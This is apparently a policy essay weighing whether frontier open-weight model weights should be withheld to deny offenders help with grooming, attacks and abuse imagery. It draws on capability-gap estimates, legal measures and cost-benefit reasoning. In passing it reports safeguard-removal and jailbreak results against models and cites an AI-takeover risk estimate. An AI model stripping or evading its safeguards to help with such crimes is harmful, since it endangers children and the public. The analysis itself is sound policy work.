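Hadley wants developers to try removing a frontier model's safeguards themselves before they publish its weights, and to publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release. He estimates that a competent team could run this test in a few weeks, and in July 2026 he knew of no major open-weight release that had come with one.

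In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately retrained the company's open-weight model before release to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They measured the model's abilities but not how much effort it took to remove the refusals, and they didn't test its help with grooming or conventional attacks. Microsoft told Reuters that it also assesses open models before release, including the risks when people host them on their own machines.

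A developer could test whether a model's safeguards can be removed or what the model can do without them, and the second test seems more useful. Hadley himself thinks that safeguards can probably be removed from every open-weight model, so the first test would nearly always have the same result. A policy that blocked release solely because safeguards could be removed would, like Harris's condition, keep all new frontier weights private. Testing the stripped model's abilities could show whether it is dangerous or merely complies with harmful requests.

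Such a test would be easier to design for explosives than for grooming. Specialists can privately check whether technical instructions are accurate. There is no agreed measure of success for grooming messages, and a developer would first need something like the study of human partners with and without a model, which nobody has yet run. Until then, a developer could at least report whether its stripped model writes better messages, or manages more conversations at once, than the open-weight models people already have.

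## Whether withholding frontier models would deny the help

If a developer keeps the weights of a new frontier model private, an offender who would have downloaded it has to use something else. Premise 4 is that this would leave him much worse off. He could use open-weight models that are already public, open-weight models that other developers will publish, or closed services. Each alternative is the basis of an objection to withholding.

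The premise is also much easier to defend if every developer withholds than if only one does. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* estimates that open-weight models capable of helping amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The estimate compares a world where such models are public with one where nobody has published any and closed models have good safeguards. A single developer can't bring about the second world by keeping its own weights private.

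### Models that are already public

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so offenders can keep doing whatever they can do with today's open-weight models. Withholding frontier models can deny them only what those models would add.

Today's open-weight models are probably good enough for much of what the two scenarios involve. The best evidence that language models help people deceive victims came from scam workers who used ChatGPT daily from late 2024. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scores 129 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability. OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025 scores 141, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152.

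Open models have also caught up with the models recent attackers could have used. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released two months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. General scores don't measure charm or knowledge of explosives, but a model that far ahead of GPT-4o is unlikely to be worse at polishing a message.

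For extortion gangs, price may matter more than capability. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were cheaper than paying for models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, has since compared prices on hacking tasks that both models could solve reliably, and found that the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. Chatting to teenagers is different work, but if the price difference is similarly large, automation could become worthwhile for gangs that couldn't afford it before. DeepSeek V4-Pro is already public, so withholding a better model wouldn't make DeepSeek V4-Pro more expensive.

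An offender who will only run a model on his own computer needs a small one, and one commenter on the forum post points out that publishing the best small model is a different decision from publishing a frontier model. Withholding the largest models would affect this offender only if someone would otherwise have hosted a copy with its safeguards removed for him, or used the large model to train a better small one.

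Supporters of withholding can accept all this and still argue that some tasks need more capability than open models have. The forum post takes this approach. It focuses on thresholds, such as giving amateurs significant help with biological weapons or speeding up AI research by half, and does not discuss grooming or ordinary attacks.

Making a bomb is the part of the two scenarios most likely to have such a threshold, because errors compound across steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has ten steps and bad advice on any of them ruins it. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step would give good advice on all ten 35% of the time. At 97% a step, it would do so 74% of the time. A modest improvement in a model could therefore make a large difference to this kind of task, though a novice could still fail for lack of materials or practical skill.

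An offender who uses a model to write to a child can read a clumsy draft and discard it before sending, so the model's errors matter less in that respect. A knife attack has hardly any technical steps to get wrong. Neither offender seems likely to gain much from the newest model.

### Developers who will publish anyway

The second objection is that if one developer withholds a model, another will soon publish something similar. How soon depends on the gap between open and closed models. Researchers usually estimate that gap by counting the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it.

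In July 2026, UK AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking and found the gap of four to seven months that Hedlin cites. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on company networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Others have measured the gap differently. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used outside data on general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla is an advocate of open models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The most recent figures are from December 2026 and come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

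| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, December 2025 | General capability | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

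None of these estimates covers grooming or attack planning, and UK AISI warns that its hacking results don't carry over to other abilities. The gap also widens between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

Raschka's figures weaken the case for a purely American ban. The best open-weight model in December was Chinese, and it was about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. If American developers had released no open-weight models that year, an offender could still have obtained the strongest one available.

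The size of the gap depends heavily on the task, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. The model set off the public quarrel of July 2026, and Moonshot published its weights later that month. Kimi K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

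A model can score nearly as well as frontier models on general tests and still be unable to finish a particular dangerous task. A similar gap could exist in advice on explosives, which would strengthen the case for withholding frontier models. The two institutes tested only hacking, so their assessment doesn't show whether it does.

#### The House chairmen's report

In November 2026 the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool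 Cursor.

Chinese developers have strong backing to keep publishing their models. According to the chairmen, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help the developers withstand heavy losses. The chairmen also write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. If so, an American company can lose some of its lead through its own chatbot even if it keeps its weights private.

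The chairmen warn that the assumed six-month lead over China "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example is GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and their evidence seems to rest on work by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete hacking tools on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Barry's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is a month or two longer than Anthropic's, a difference that could matter for defending a bank but matters little for stopping a groomer.

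The chairmen want more American open-weight models to compete with the Chinese ones. Their first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open-source models was moving through Congress in September. Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that Washington had by then "debated a ban and declined it".

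This could change. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay this way, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

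The weights were public by early September anyway. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. But premise 4 would be much stronger if Chinese and American developers withheld their frontier models together, and Z.ai's delay is at least a small sign that Chinese developers might consider it.

### What defenders could do with a few months

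Supporters of withholding reply that a delay is useful even if others eventually catch up. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic tried to use it that way by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders before attackers had anything comparable. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

A head start is unusually useful for software because the model that could help an attacker find a flaw can help the software's maker find it first, and a repair protects everyone who installs it. Some evidence is encouraging. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Repairs may partly explain this, but attackers may also have been slow to adopt the model, or investigators may have been unable to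 tell which model they used. The House chairmen describe breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model, so attackers don't necessarily wait for the newest release.

Grooming does not exploit a flaw that a company could find and repair in the same way. A delay would probably be most useful for detection. If platforms have newer models than offenders do, their software may improve at recognising suspicious conversations faster than offenders improve at disguising them. Encryption would still limit where this works.

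Other protections depend little on any particular model. Platforms can stop unknown adults from messaging children, and schools can teach children how groomers behave. These measures would help even against an offender who doesn't use AI, and there's no reason to wait for a frontier model to start them. They would take longer than three to six months to put in place, so a delay of that length wouldn't help much.

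How useful a delay is against attacks depends on whether the attacker needs something that a supplier can refuse to sell. According to the forum post, much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of the early risk from AI-assisted biological weapons. For bombs, the closest equivalent is controlling the sale of chemicals that can be made into explosives. If testing showed that a new model made some uncontrolled product more useful to a bomb-maker, a government could usefully spend a six-month delay restricting its sale before the weights became public. Sales controls could not stop an attacker who uses something he already owns, such as a kitchen knife.

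A delay also prevents some crimes directly, even if defenders don't use the extra time. If a new model would lead to 12 extra crimes a year, keeping it from offenders for three months would prevent about three. A similar delay for every later model would prevent more crimes each time a model offered offenders something new. For tasks that public models already do well enough, a new model leads to almost no extra crimes, so delaying it prevents almost none.

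### Help from closed models

Withholding frontier models also achieves little if the offender can get the same help from a closed service. The scam workers and most of the attackers discussed earlier reportedly used closed services, and many closed chatbots answered testers who posed as attackers. By December 2025, UK AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

The reply is that operators can see and repair these failures, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. The institute's own results give this argument some support. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as another's, though the models were released only six months apart. Fasano and colleagues also report that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on, though Claude is their own company's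 product.

This is a good reply when the request is recognisably dangerous, as requests about explosives or abuse images often are. It is much weaker for grooming, because a chatbot that answers an innocent-looking request hasn't failed in a way the operator could fix.

How much withholding achieves therefore depends on how well closed services refuse and report offenders. If a closed service would do nine-tenths of what an offender wants, withholding weights can deny him at most the other tenth. As closed services get stricter, a private copy becomes more useful to offenders, and withholding it would deny them more. Someone who thinks withholding isn't worthwhile because today's closed chatbots are too lax might reasonably change their mind if the chatbots improved.

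### Which tasks withholding would affect

Withholding a model's weights denies an offender help with a task only if public models can't already do it well enough, nobody else will soon publish one that can, and closed services reliably refuse to help with it. Few of the tasks in the two scenarios meet all three conditions.

| Task | Are public open-weight models good enough? | Would closed services help? | What withholding would deny |
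|---|---|---|---|
| Translating or polishing messages to a child | Yes | Usually, if the request looks innocent | Almost nothing |
| Keeping up many extortion conversations | Probably | Often, though the operator may notice | Little |
| Advice on a knife attack or a similarly simple one | Yes, as far as advice is needed | Often, if the user gives an innocent reason | Almost nothing |
| Finding and correcting mistakes in bomb-making | Uncertain | They refuse more often than on simpler attacks | Perhaps some months of better advice |
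| Making abuse images and video | Yes, but newer models do better | Most prohibit it, with lapses such as Grok's | Later improvements, especially in video |

These answers are judgments from the evidence so far, since nobody has tested these tasks on successive open-weight models. The answer about extortion is the least certain. A future model might run hundreds of convincing conversations by itself, with a voice and a moving face, and withholding that model could deny gangs a good deal of help.

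Premise 4 fails for grooming messages and simple attacks, because the offender already has what he needs. It is somewhat stronger for bombs, and stronger still for abuse video. Even in those two cases, if only American developers withheld their frontier models, they would delay offenders by a few months at most and, based on the figures for December 2026, might not delay them at all.

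## Weighing the harm against the value of open models

Premise 5 is that the harm avoided by withholding frontier weights outweighs the benefits lost. If withholding would at most delay some bomb-makers and makers of abuse videos by a few months, the harm avoided is small in most versions of the two scenarios. But the benefits lost might be even smaller, and supporters of open models have rarely measured them.

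### What open models give

Nobody has a good estimate of what open-weight models are worth to an economy. Özcan and colleagues admit that direct studies are scarce, so they infer the value from figures about related fields rather than AI models. They cite a European Commission study that attributed €65–95 billion of EU output a year to open science, and another that projected open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

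The use of open models is better documented. By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open projects in generative AI in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. Many of the new contributors were in Asia, Africa and Latin America. These counts show that people want the models, but they don't measure how much worse off people would be with a closed service.

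Open models are attractive partly because they cost less. When the UK AI Security Institute compared an open and a closed model on hacking tasks, the closed one cost about 45 times as much. Companies like Airbnb can afford closed models but use open ones for some work, which is fairly good evidence that the saving is real.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the value of being able to run a model independently. Any company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model for 19 days, whereas a company running downloaded weights on its own machines could have carried on. Nobody can take an open-weight model away from people who have downloaded it, whether they are lawful users or terrorists.

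The privacy of open models also brings both harm and value. A clinic or law firm may want to use a model to read documents it can't send to an outside company. Anthropic's trouble with customers over keeping their data suggests that at least some customers care about this.

Some safety research also needs the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, retrained models in their tests of filtered training data, which few closed services would let an outsider do. But a commenter on the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* saw little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open-weight models. They mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, withholding frontier weights would hinder this research less than defenders of open models suppose.

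Child-protection and counter-terrorism bodies have obvious uses for open models. A police force could search seized chat logs without sending them to a company, and a charity could simulate grooming dialogues, as *StagePilot* does. This benefit is plausible, but there is little published evidence on how many of these bodies use open models or whether closed ones would serve them as well.

Premise 5 concerns only what frontier weights would add to the models already public, so all these benefits should be measured against those models, just as the harms are. If a groomer loses little when a developer withholds a new model, because older ones are good enough, a clinic that only needs letters summarised loses little too.

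The discount probably isn't equal, though. Programmers and scientists often work at the limit of what models can do, so a better model is worth a lot to them. Models can already write a friendly message to a teenager with ease. For text, lawful users therefore probably gain more from each new release than these offenders do.

### Estimated deaths against estimated benefits

The forum post sets deaths against benefits explicitly, for open-weight models that could give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons. It reasons in four steps:

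1. Covid killed about 30 million people. Such models might raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1%. The author's overall estimate is about 100,000 expected deaths a year.
2. At $1–10 million a life, a range that allows for wider economic damage, this comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year.
3. To match that, publishing the weights would have to add roughly 0.1–1% to GDP, compared with releasing the same models as closed services. The author doubts that it would, so on ordinary benefits alone publication does more harm than good.
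4. But open models also help outside researchers make AI safer and make the public more aware of it. The author thinks there is roughly a 30% chance of AI taking control from humanity, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Reducing that danger probably outweighs the deaths in step 1.

The first step is imprecise, because a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, not 100,000. Reaching 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.33% or some allowance for worse pandemics and copycat attacks, both of which the author mentions. The author also calls the estimate quite uncertain.

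The fourth step determines the result. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so the benefit of a year of publication would equal its harm if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. The author doesn't try to show that it would. The author calls publication "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and won't campaign for such releases. But the author also thinks people worried mainly about AI taking over shouldn't campaign against them, at least until models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. The case for publishing would also weaken if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

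#### Smaller harms

The first three steps are easy to apply to terrorism. The Lords committee counted 93 deaths in England and Wales over 18 years, or about five a year. If open frontier models doubled that rate, which is far more than the evidence suggests, there would be five extra deaths a year. At the post's price of $1–10 million per death, these would cost $5–50 million a year, or less than 0.002% of the British economy. Even a very small economic benefit from open models would exceed that.

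This estimate leaves out most of what people fear about terrorism. An attack injures many more people than it kills, and it can change laws, elections and relations between communities. A bad year could also be far worse than the average. But even if the estimate were a hundred times higher, the cost would be below 0.2% of the economy, and withholding open models would prevent little of it.

One of the post's commenters mentions a contest that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply. Contestants had plenty of ideas, yet terrorists rarely carry out such attacks. This suggests that a shortage of ideas isn't what limits attacks, which counts against the ordinary terrorist scenario. The commenter meant it as an objection to the estimate for pandemics, but it is weak there because a handful of competent attackers could be enough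 to cause one.

The first step doesn't work for child sexual abuse, because deaths are a very poor measure of its harm. A government could count victims instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would spend £1 million to spare one child from abuse, and that withholding frontier weights would cost the country £500 million a year. To justify that cost, withholding would have to spare 500 children a year, or 50 if the government would spend £10 million per child. For grooming messages, the evidence on premise 4 gives little reason to expect that it would spare even 50.

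Many people will object to weighing grooming against the benefits of open models, because the benefits go mostly to adults and companies while the harm falls on children who never agreed to the exchange. A pandemic, by contrast, threatens everyone, including the people who benefit from open models. This difference is a good reason to give the children's interests extra weight, perhaps a great deal of it, but it doesn't justify a policy that would protect hardly any of them.

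The fourth step does not help with either scenario. Any ordinary crime is negligible compared with 1.6 billion deaths, so a reader who accepts the step would publish a model almost regardless of the evidence on abusers and terrorists. Without that step, the case for publishing has to rest on price, privacy, independence and research.

### British law

Premise 5 is also weaker if governments can prevent most of the same harm by narrower means. One of these is to make it a crime to create or keep AI models built for child abuse, and Britain has gone furthest with this.

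Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in April. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers programs, files and online services made or adapted for creating sexual images of children or for "facilitating the creation of" them. Before the Act, the adapted models were legal even though the images were not. The UK government's factsheet on the Act mentions a web page that linked to models adapted to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. Some offenders make significant profits by selling such models, according to the factsheet.

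The offence doesn't restrict open release. The factsheet says it "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who adapt models for abuse. Hall would draw much the same line for terrorism. A site that hosts models is safe from prosecution if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. This offence doesn't require the site to search for such files.

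A model adapted to write ordinary grooming messages would seem to fall outside the offence, which is about images, but the word "facilitating" leaves some doubt. A prosecutor might argue that a language model adapted to coax sexual photographs out of children helps to create those photographs, though nothing in the factsheet suggests that the government intended this.

The offence did not take effect when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. In August the Act's published text still marked it as not in force, along with the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

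#### Authorised testing

The Act also gives ministers the power to let approved organisations test AI models for illegal material without committing a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers would do this through regulations, which need Parliament's approval. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, technology companies and child-safety charities could test models before release.

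This could remove the legal obstacle to testing in Britain that OpenAI described in the United States. But the power doesn't require anyone to test models or act on the results. It also adds little for grooming messages, since researchers could already test whether models produce them.

#### Duties on chatbots and platforms

Another power in the Act does cover text. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires many websites and apps to protect users from illegal content, but it misses some chatbots. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the 2023 law doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search other sites and it doesn't produce pornography. Because of this gap, Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service in the same way.

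Ministers can now close this gap by regulation. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the new duties could cover illegal content that an AI service produces and people's use of the service to commit or facilitate the most serious offences listed in the Online Safety Act. The memorandum refers to terrorism and child sexual exploitation. So a chatbot company could have to deal with users who want help with grooming or planning an attack, even if the text its chatbot produces isn't itself illegal.

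The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation that opened on 8 December and closes on 26 January 2027. Regulations are due later that year. Ofcom could then fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

In March the House of Lords voted for a harsher measure that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation. In June, Osborne Clarke judged that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

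These duties would apply to whoever provides a service, which could include someone who offers the public a chatbot running on a large model with its safeguards removed, even from abroad. A copy on an offender's own machine has no provider, so the duties wouldn't cover it.

A groomer still has to send his messages, usually through a platform. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the rules treat AI-made content shared by users exactly like content written by people. A platform's duties are therefore the same whether the offender wrote his own messages, used ChatGPT or ran a private model. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger rules in November. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects the whole regime to be in place by mid-2027. Encryption limits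 what a platform can see, but these are the only duties discussed here that apply to the service the child is using.

Older laws also cover some text. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess advice on sexually abusing children, and the 2026 Act extends this to guides for making AI abuse images. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to keep information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Police could presumably use these laws against someone who saved a model's answers, though a friendly message to a child would not count as a guide.

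### European law

The EU is introducing a similar criminal law. In June 2026 its negotiators agreed on a revised directive on child sexual abuse to replace the 2011 one. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026) cites the spread of AI-made abuse material as one reason for the revision. The directive will make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems for making such material. The IWF (2026) welcomed this change as closing a critical gap.

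The directive covers slightly more text than the new British offence. Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse* reports that the directive also covers possessing or distributing instructions for committing these crimes. A saved guide to grooming would be the obvious example, but an individual grooming message would not be one.

The June agreement was political, and the European Parliament and the Council still had to adopt the text formally, according to EUbusiness. WeProtect Global Alliance, which campaigns against online child abuse, expected them to do so in the autumn. National parliaments then have to write a directive into their own law, which commonly takes a couple of years.

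A second European measure could affect developers of open models more. In May negotiators provisionally agreed to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the amendment bans systems meant for making abuse images or sexual images of people who haven't consented. It also bans placing a system on the EU market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent such images. Companies had until 2 December to comply.

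The rule concerns images, and its effect on open-weight image models depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable" measures. If careful filtering of the training data is enough, developers can keep publishing. If the measures have to withstand a determined user, perhaps no open image model could qualify, and the rule would amount to the ban that Harris's condition would have produced.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does cover language models. Özcan and colleagues note that the code takes into account how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. Developers are asked to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

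### Monitoring and tiered release

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with agreed thresholds and act if a model crossed them.

President Biden's executive order had commissioned NTIA's report, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation still does some of the kind of monitoring NTIA had in mind, including tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But the published tests of Kimi K3 covered hacking, and testing only for hacking would not reveal whether open models had become much better at running extortion conversations.

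Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They point out that one company can now publish, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Licence terms offer little protection, because an offender can ignore them.

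The proposal has no legal force. In principle it would cover text, since it applies to a whole model. But without an accepted test of how much a model helps a groomer, a developer could not prove that this risk was manageable. Regulators might then block every release or ignore grooming altogether, depending on how strict they were.

### What narrower measures leave uncovered

| Measure | Status | Does it reach text? | Does it reach a model on a private computer? |
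|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on abuse-image generators | Law since April 2026, not in force in August | Barely | Yes, if police find it |
| UK power to authorise testing | Law, but needs regulations | Aimed at images | Only by improving models before release |
| UK power over AI services | Law, with consultation until January 2027 | Yes | No |
| UK duties on platforms | Partly in force, with stronger rules announced in November 2026 | Yes | Indirectly, when the offender contacts a child |
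| EU child sexual abuse directive | Agreed in June 2026, subject to formal adoption | Instructions only | Yes, if police find it |
| EU AI Act ban | Provisionally agreed in May 2026, with compliance due by 2 December | No | Only by improving models before release |
| NTIA's monitoring | Recommended in 2024, without a binding programme | In principle | No |
| Tiered release | Proposal | In principle | Only by delaying or preventing release |

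The new criminal laws mostly cover images, where the evidence of harm is strongest. They can be enforced against someone using a private model only after police have found that person, though they may deter people from selling or hosting adapted models. The rules that cover text apply mainly to services and platforms. None of these measures would stop a careful person from asking a private model how to carry out an attack.

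Withholding frontier weights wouldn't stop him either, because he could use an older open-weight model. The fair comparison is between the narrower measures alone and the same measures plus withholding. For grooming messages and simple attacks, withholding adds almost no protection and takes something of value from lawful users, so premise 5 fails in those cases.

Abuse video is a harder case because newer open models give offenders better tools. But a developer could withhold the part of a system that makes realistic video and publish the rest, without affecting programmers and researchers who want a language model.

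For bombs, whether the harm outweighs the value of release depends on the model. If tests of a copy with its safeguards removed showed that it could correct bomb-making mistakes that public models can't, the developer would have a good reason to delay that release. This supports testing models before release, but not withholding frontier weights as a general rule.

### The four horsemen

Some people distrust the two scenarios because they think the examples persuade by being horrible. This complaint is at least as old as the public internet.

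In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while leaving officials with access to the keys. Campaigners for private encryption fought the plan, and it collapsed within a few years. One campaigner, the engineer Timothy May, called the criminals officials liked to mention the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", usually listed as terrorists, paedophiles, drug dealers and money launderers. The charge was that a government could win support for restricting almost any technology by naming whichever of the four frightened people most. Terrorists and paedophiles now appear in the argument against open weights.

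Like open-weight models, encryption software has a huge number of lawful uses, can run on a private computer, and can't be recalled once a copy is public. The examples used in both debates also make disagreement awkward, because a person who questions the policy can seem indifferent to abused children.

The comparison with encryption is weaker when it comes to the harm restriction causes. A thief or a foreign spy might exploit a key held by the government, so the key endangers everyone who relies on the encryption. Withholding weights creates no such weakness, and most people could go on using closed models. Someone can therefore defend private encryption and, without contradiction, want developers to withhold some weights.

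The history of encryption also shows that a warning can be both politically convenient and true. Officials were right that criminals would use encryption. Offenders groom children on encrypted apps, and Europol says this makes them harder to catch. But criminal use was never enough to justify restricting everyone else, and most democracies have kept strong encryption legal because banks, journalists and families need it too.

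### Availability cascades

Glazzard and his co-authors, the Coventry University scholars who doubt that AI will transform terrorism, have a less cynical explanation for the fear, one that doesn't require anyone to be lying. They describe it as an availability cascade, a term that Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein introduced in 1999. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When a vivid example of a threat circulates, the threat seems more likely, so more people mention it, and it comes to mind even more easily.

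Some of the evidence on the two scenarios has lost accuracy or context as it spread. Francis described a residual category of 3,000 reports as 3,000 cases of AI grooming in chatrooms. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism reported a third of answers as a third of models. The British government's factsheet gives the 26,385% rise in AI abuse videos twice without mentioning that the count started at 13. The percentage is correct, but someone who remembers only that figure will greatly overestimate how common the videos are.

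A cascade explains how a belief spreads but not whether it is true. The idea best fits the warnings about grooming messages, because so few documented cases support them. It fits attack planning less well than it did when Hall knew of one case. Tech Against Terrorism has since counted more than 30, although people also find more cases once they start looking.

The charge of scaremongering hardly fits AI-generated abuse images. Analysts have examined thousands of them, and a survivor's face appears in new ones. The British government also says that offenders use AI images to groom and blackmail children. Dismissing both scenarios as scaremongering ignores this evidence. But the evidence concerns image generators, so it doesn't justify withholding language models.

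### The dispute over funding

Terrorist misuse of AI is horrifying and already happening, but Hadley thinks AI safety funders neglect it in favour of more remote catastrophes. His own organisation paid for its benchmark, while the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the laboratory trial in biology.

Hadley runs the kind of organisation that would receive the money if these priorities changed, which is a reason to check what he says. His claim has partial support, because the Global Network on Extremism and Technology found the same neglect in AI companies' own work. Leading AI companies, and employees who own shares in them, also have an interest, and one commenter on the forum post finds it suspicious that they consider open models so dangerous.

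Funders could reasonably argue that anyone who wants to save the most lives should spend more on biology. If the forum post's estimate is even roughly right, pandemics made possible by open models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, while terrorism in England and Wales killed about five a year. But this compares a guess about events that haven't happened with a count of actual deaths.

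Importance isn't the only consideration in funding research, either, because a neglected question can be cheap to make progress on even if it matters less. Child abuse and terrorism have prompted many speeches and several new laws, but nobody has yet run a trial of how much a model helps one adult win another's trust. A funder could pay for such a trial without giving up its work on pandemics.
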